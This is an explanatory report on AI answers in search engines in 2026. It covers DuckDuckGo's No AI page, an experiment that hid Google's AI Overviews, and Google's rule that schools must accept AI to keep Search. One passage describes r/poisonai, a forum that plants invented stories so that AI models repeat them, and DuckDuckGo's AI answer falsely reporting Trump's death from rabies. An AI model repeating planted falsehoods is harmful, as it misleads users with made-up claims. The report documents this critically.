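AI Mode's billion monthly users are harder to dismiss. While AI Mode was a tab, people generally had to choose it, so a visit showed at least some curiosity. But a monthly user may have opened it only once and asked no more than one question. The figure became even less informative from 19 May, because anyone who typed a follow-up question under an AI Overview would enter AI Mode without looking for it.

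Use of AI Overviews shows even less about preference, because they are on by default and have no off switch. People who read them and people who scroll past them in annoyance are both doing searches with an AI Overview on the page. People also keep defaults they don't particularly like, since changing them takes effort and the alternative may be worse in other ways. Someone who hates AI Overviews may stay with Google because it is good at finding local businesses. The same caution applies to DuckDuckGo's claim that Search Assist is popular, which Bazbaz repeated to Tom's Guide in May, because that feature is also on by default.

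A record number of searches does not prove that people approve, since they also search again when an answer fails them. Revenue does not prove it either, because it measures what advertisers pay. Continued use of Google also does not show that people are content with it. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports that the analytics company Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still used Google, while other research found that people were making fewer searches and clicking less.

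### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

One way to tell whether people want a feature or just use it is to remove it for a randomly chosen group and see whether they miss it. Agarwal and Sen (2026) did this in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, using a Chrome extension that changed Google's results page as it loaded. They collected data from 7 January to 10 February 2026, so DuckDuckGo's vote took place in the middle of the experiment.

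The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension also checked the past 20 days of browsing to exclude people who hardly used the computer except for surveys. Of 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 took part, according to PPC Land. The researchers removed 19 who rated search quality for Google.

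They then assigned each person at random to one of three versions of Google for two weeks:

- The control group, of 396 people, saw Google as usual.
- For 374 people, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- For 295 people, the extension sent every search to AI Mode.

Google produced an AI Overview for about 41% of searches. When it did, people who saw the AI Overview clicked on an average of 0.37 links to outside websites per search, excluding ads, compared with 0.62 for people whose extension hid it. In the revised paper of June 2026, the researchers put the reduction at 39.8%. The share of these searches that ended without such a click was 73% when the AI Overview was shown and 54% when it was hidden. On searches that would not have produced an AI Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if hiding the AI Overviews caused the difference.

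Pew Research Center's browsing data from March 2025 had shown a similar pattern. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) covers 900 US adults, who clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. But AI Overviews appear for particular kinds of query, and people may click less on results for those queries even without an Overview, a possibility that a randomized experiment can rule out.

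Hiding AI Overviews did not change participants' satisfaction with Google. At the end of the study, they rated Google from 1 to 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, and both groups averaged about 4 on each. More than 95% of each group said they had noticed no change to Google or were not sure whether there had been one. Participants whose AI Overviews were hidden by the extension had been counted as users of the feature until then, but few of them seem to have missed it.

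Removing the AI answers left people's average satisfaction with their results unchanged. This counts against Google's claim that AI Overviews make people happier with their results, and equally against treating DuckDuckGo's vote as representative of the public. The average could in principle hide two groups, one pleased by the change and the other annoyed, but people with strong feelings about AI Overviews would probably have noticed when they disappeared.

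The result applies only to people who still used Google as their main search engine in January 2026, which excludes anyone who had already left because they disliked AI answers. The experiment was also short, at two weeks, and a rating of Google as a whole may not reflect a small gain in convenience on two searches in five. Participants were not given a way to turn AI answers on or off themselves, and people may value that option even if they are equally satisfied with and without the feature.

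The clicks show that even people with doubts about the AI answers used them, though they relied on them less than others did. When the extension hid the AI Overviews, participants who had said they were comfortable with AI tools clicked on about 0.28 more links per search, and those who were less comfortable clicked on about 0.15 more.

Almost all of the effect came from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference to clicks. The researchers caution that Google's systems choose the position, so queries with an Overview at the top may differ from those with one lower down.

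Google has argued that AI Overviews bring websites fewer idle visits and more interested ones. In Agarwal and Sen's data, people who clicked stayed on the page about as long and left again just as often whether or not they had seen AI Overviews. Ad clicks did not change measurably either, so advertising income gives Google little reason to remove the feature.

The experiment was less conclusive about how often people search. People in the control group made about 98 searches each in two weeks, and people without AI Overviews made about 5 fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews do not materially affect the number of searches, but their margin of error runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more. In Google's internal experiment, AI Overviews raised usage by over 10% on the queries that trigger them, which suggests that people without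 them would make about 4 fewer searches. The new result is therefore compatible with both Google's figure and no effect.

Readers may use AI answers differently when the answers draw on the site's own articles. Before launching AI answers in its site search, The Washington Post tested them on 37,561 readers in October and November 2024. It showed 10,922 readers an AI answer citing up to five of its articles above the usual results, and showed the rest only the usual results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that the AI answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased the information they had in common. Both findings concern what people read, not whether they preferred the new page.

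### When AI replaces the list of links

Many more of the participants whom Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode dropped out. Some installed other extensions that add a short code to each Google search to bring back a plain page of links. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale than the control group did. They also rated information quality 1.15 points lower and the ease of finding information 0.87 points lower, and they clicked on fewer outside links, 0.36 per search against 0.53.

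Because so many people left, the researchers treat these results as exploratory. The people who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, so the average participant may have disliked it more than the scores show.

Pichai could still be right. The extension forced AI Mode on every search, even when people only wanted to reach a particular website, whereas Google's users could open it for questions that suited it. The same person can enjoy using AI Mode to plan a holiday and be exasperated by it when looking for a login page. Google has also replaced the model behind AI Mode since January.

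A later experiment on a single task had a similar result. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), participants looked for a live event they would like to attend, some using only an AI chat. The researchers measured in dollars how much each person valued their chosen event, using a pricing method designed so that answering honestly was the best strategy. People who had only the chat valued their events less, took longer to find them, and were less satisfied with both the event and the search. Some of them went back and forth with the chat for a long time before finding an event they liked.

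## What DuckDuckGo and Google changed by December 2026

After the vote, DuckDuckGo made its AI features easier to turn off, but it left them on by default and showed Search Assist more often in five additional languages. In December 2026, Google still gave ordinary users no setting to turn off AI Overviews. In November it had told American schools that students could have Google Search with its AI features or not at all, and DuckDuckGo offered schools its own search engine. Los Angeles schools kept Google Search and hid the AI Overviews, probably with another company's software. By early December, Google had not agreed to let schools have Search without AI.

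### Turning AI off in DuckDuckGo

DuckDuckGo already had off switches for its AI features, but they were in different places. According to DuckDuckGo's instructions, a person using its browser had to turn off Duck.ai in both the browser settings and the search settings, then set Search Assist to "never". Between July and September 2026, the company added a single browser button, labelled "Use DuckDuckGo Without AI", that disables Duck.ai, hides AI answers in search and filters known AI spam sites out of image results. DuckDuckGo (2026) announced the button for phones and for Mac and Windows computers.

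The button is part of DuckDuckGo's own browser. People who use DuckDuckGo in Chrome or Firefox can bookmark the No AI page or install the extensions the company was promoting in May, which make No AI search the default.

DuckDuckGo says the No AI page works the same as its ordinary search engine, except that it has no AI features and has an image filter. Articles written by a language model can therefore still appear among the links. DuckDuckGo can remove its own AI answers by not generating them, but to remove AI-written articles it would have to work out how each page was written. A blocklist like the one for images would miss the many ordinary sites that publish both human and AI writing.

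The page is therefore a better fit for people who want to choose and judge their own sources than for people who want to avoid AI-written text. DuckDuckGo says only that it filters AI-generated content "as best we can". It also promises to keep the page available if it adds more AI products.

### More AI in DuckDuckGo's search and browser

DuckDuckGo was adding AI features quickly. In January, nearly all Search Assist answers were in English. By the end of September, they were appearing more often on searches in French, Italian, German, Dutch and Spanish. DuckDuckGo did not say how much more often, and it did not update the figure Sobula had mentioned in January, a quarter of searches.

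About a dozen of the changes DuckDuckGo announced for the third quarter extended or improved its AI features. Users could send the same question to a second model and compare the replies, highlight text on a web page and ask Duck.ai about it, or choose a model from DuckDuckGo's homepage. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was free to everyone, while GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol were for subscribers, so DuckDuckGo has a financial reason to make sure people notice Duck.ai.

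These additions were consistent with the campaign, which had called for AI to be optional, and turning it off became easier during the year.

The 90% vote for No AI is weak support for making No AI DuckDuckGo's default, partly because the question did not mention defaults. Weinberg's own estimate that DuckDuckGo's users were about evenly split is a stronger argument against the company's choice to leave AI answers on, because an even split supports leaving them off just as much. YouGov's finding that only 21% of US adults wanted AI summaries to be the default also counts against that choice, although YouGov asked about search engines in general.

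DuckDuckGo can reply that Search Assist gets good ratings, though people who have turned it off have no say in them.

### The false report of Trump's death

In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI answers falsely stated that President Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President JD Vance, who had also died of it. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, traced the story partly to r/poisonai, a forum on Reddit whose members invent false information in the hope that AI models will repeat it. Vance's death from rabies was one of their favourite inventions.

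Dellinger also blamed the AI for combining its sources badly and making up connections between them. He did not think the error was entirely DuckDuckGo's fault, because the company uses models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. But DuckDuckGo's own software decides when to show an AI answer, so the company is still partly responsible. *Everything is not okay with DuckDuckGo and its AI* (Mirchandani, 2026) treated the case as an example of how coordinated misinformation can mislead AI systems.

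The error shows that a short answer offers little protection when its source is false, which weakens Weinberg's argument that short answers are safer. In an ordinary list of results, a reader might have seen that the claim came from a forum called "poisonai" and ignored it.

People who had turned Search Assist off would not have seen the AI text, though the Reddit posts could still have appeared among their links. People who had never opened the settings could have seen the AI text. The product changes DuckDuckGo announced for the following three months included no safeguard against planted stories, but the company calls the list a selection of its best updates, so it may have made others.

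### What Google's users could turn off

Google made no comparable change for individual users. At the end of November, TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) reported that Google had no setting for removing AI Overviews and considered them and AI Mode integral to search. Google had given much the same reason on its help page since 2024.

People who disliked AI Overviews could still use the Web filter, a third-party extension or another search engine, but the May redesign had made AI Mode harder to avoid.

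Google's AI Overviews sometimes suggested DuckDuckGo's No AI page, apparently in reply to searches such as "no AI". DuckDuckGo posted a screenshot of one such Overview in June, according to *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results* (Bonggolto, 2026).

### The dispute over schools

The argument over an off switch became much more prominent in November, when it reached American schools. Many of them depend on Google for Chromebook laptops and for Google Classroom, where teachers set and collect work. In July, *Google's AI Search Is a Minefield for Schools, and There's No Way* (2026) had already described a report by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families. The report called Google's AI search an "unacceptable risk" for students. Schools could not disable the AI without also disabling Search.

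In August, Google turned on its Gemini chatbot inside Google Classroom for many students. Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* says the change affected only schools that had already given students access to Gemini or a related product. But Google had not asked the schools first, and several administrators told The New York Times that they found out afterwards.

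In September, the two largest school districts in the country, New York and Los Angeles, announced one-year bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's covers school devices for students of every age. Both districts said they would use the year to write policies.

On 3 November Google said it would reverse its default for schools by turning off Gemini and Google Search for all school students' accounts until an administrator turned them on. Phillips (2026), Google's vice-president for education, announced the change in *Designing responsible AI for learning*. In passages quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*, Google said it was responding to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and that schools should have control over AI in their classrooms. It promised more details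 in the coming months, before the change took effect.

The announcement did not state outright that schools had to accept AI to have Search. Phillips told The New York Times, which published his remarks the same day, that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that students at schools that banned AI "will not have access to search". AI Overviews are generative AI, which the Los Angeles district had banned on school devices. Under the rule, the district could drop Google Search, relax its ban or find a way to hide the AI answers.

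In response, Senator Bernie Sanders accused Google of "extortion", and New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, wrote that no corporation should be able to dictate how the city teaches its children. *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Google's reply that it was giving schools "more choice, not less". Schools did gain the choice to leave Gemini off while using Search, but they could not have Search without the AI answers.

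Google also said it would make its AI answers better for learning. If a student pasted in a physics problem, for example, Search would guide them through it in steps without giving the answer straight away. Google planned to start testing this in some American schools later in November. The change addresses the worry that students will copy answers, but it doesn't help schools that want students to find and compare sources themselves. *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) gives the example of a search for "mitochondria", which produces a diagram and a list of functions at the top of the page. A student who reads that has less reason to look through the results or open a book.

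#### DuckDuckGo's offer

DuckDuckGo responded within a day or two. Weinberg posted a link to instructions for making DuckDuckGo the default search engine across a school, and offered help. Bazbaz was more aggressive, accusing Google of behaving like a monopolist that thinks people are powerless and urging schools to prove it wrong. The company also told the news site TechCrunch that Google could easily turn off the AI features for schools. These remarks appear in *DuckDuckGo пропонує свої послуги школам на тлі негативної реакції домінування штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report.

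The offer had an obvious commercial purpose. Google has said that schools use about 50 million Chromebooks and that Google Classroom has more than 150 million users worldwide, so even a small share of these would be a large gain for DuckDuckGo. DuckDuckGo's ordinary search shows AI answers by default, so a school that switched and had a ban like the one in Los Angeles would need to turn them off or send students to the No AI page.

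#### What the schools did

The Los Angeles school district kept Google Search but removed its AI answers. Parents who wanted limits on technology spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee on Friday 13 November. By Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared from searches on the district's devices, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). The district had not announced the change, which parents confirmed by filming their children's laptop screens.

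The district, which has half a million students, later said it had temporarily suspended the feature to keep searches "age-appropriate and safe". It did not explain how, but it probably used another company's filter. It had already blocked AI Mode for students, but not staff, at the start of the school year. Fairfax County in Virginia wrote its own browser plug-ins to remove AI answers. TechSpot pointed out that such tools depend on how Google builds its results pages, so a redesign could stop them working.

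At the committee meeting, board member Kelly Gonez called Google's announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". She did not believe it was a coincidence that the announcement came so soon after the two largest districts had restricted AI. Merod (2026) reported in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* on 1 December that opposition from large districts was growing. A week later, Altavena found that the dispute was still unresolved. There was resistance in Chicago as well as Los Angeles, and software companies were competing to offer schools a way around the rule.

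Google switched Gemini from on by default in August to off by default in November, but did not make a similar change to AI answers in Search. The new controls had not yet taken effect when Google announced them, so the threat to cut off Search was a warning about the future.

### Whether Google could separate AI from Search

Google's claim that AI and Search are deeply integrated is partly right. Search engines have used machine learning for years to rank pages and interpret queries, and removing it all would make the results worse. But the schools objected to AI-written text on the results page, and that text is much easier to leave out.

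Google already leaves its AI summary out of most searches, and participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were just as satisfied without it. Google could presumably also save the Web filter as a preference on students' accounts.

All this supports DuckDuckGo's claim that Google could provide the switch, even though the claim comes from a competitor. Google may have other reasons for refusing, such as the work of maintaining a separate version of Search or a belief that students benefit from AI answers. *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access to Google’s* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a critic of educational technology who thought Google was simply trying to force people to use AI.

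### What a default decides

DuckDuckGo's campaign was about having a choice, but a choice in a settings menu helps only people who open the menu, and everyone else gets the default.

| Feature | Default in late 2026 | For someone who never opens the settings | For someone who wants to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGo's Search Assist | on | AI answers appear on some searches | one setting turns them off |
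| Google's AI Overviews | on | AI answers appear on some searches | no off switch, only the Web filter or outside tools |
| Gemini for school students, under Google's November plan | off | no chatbot | an administrator can turn it on |
| Google Search for school students, under the same plan | off | no Google Search | an administrator can turn it on, with AI answers included |

DuckDuckGo and Google thus both show AI answers to people who never open the settings and didn't ask for them. The off switch matters only to people who look for it, and they may be a small group. According to Pappis, about 13% of US adults had disabled AI features in search or in their browser.

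Leaving AI answers on by default helps people discover them. Someone who has never seen one is unlikely to search a menu for it and may miss something useful. If they are off by default, people who would dislike them don't have to do anything and avoid errors such as the rabies story. The default probably makes little difference to most people's satisfaction, judging by Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but it matters to the websites that lose clicks to AI answers.

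DuckDuckGo's "on-demand" setting for Search Assist avoids much of this conflict. If it were the default, people could still discover the feature from its button, but only those who asked for AI text would see it, and they would need an extra click. It would also suit the 28% in Verasight's survey who would turn AI answers off for some searches but not all.

The same compromise could work in schools, where an administrator chooses for students who often cannot change the setting themselves. Google's plan makes that choice harder because leaving AI off also takes Google Search away from every student. Many schools may therefore turn the AI on, even though it is off by default.
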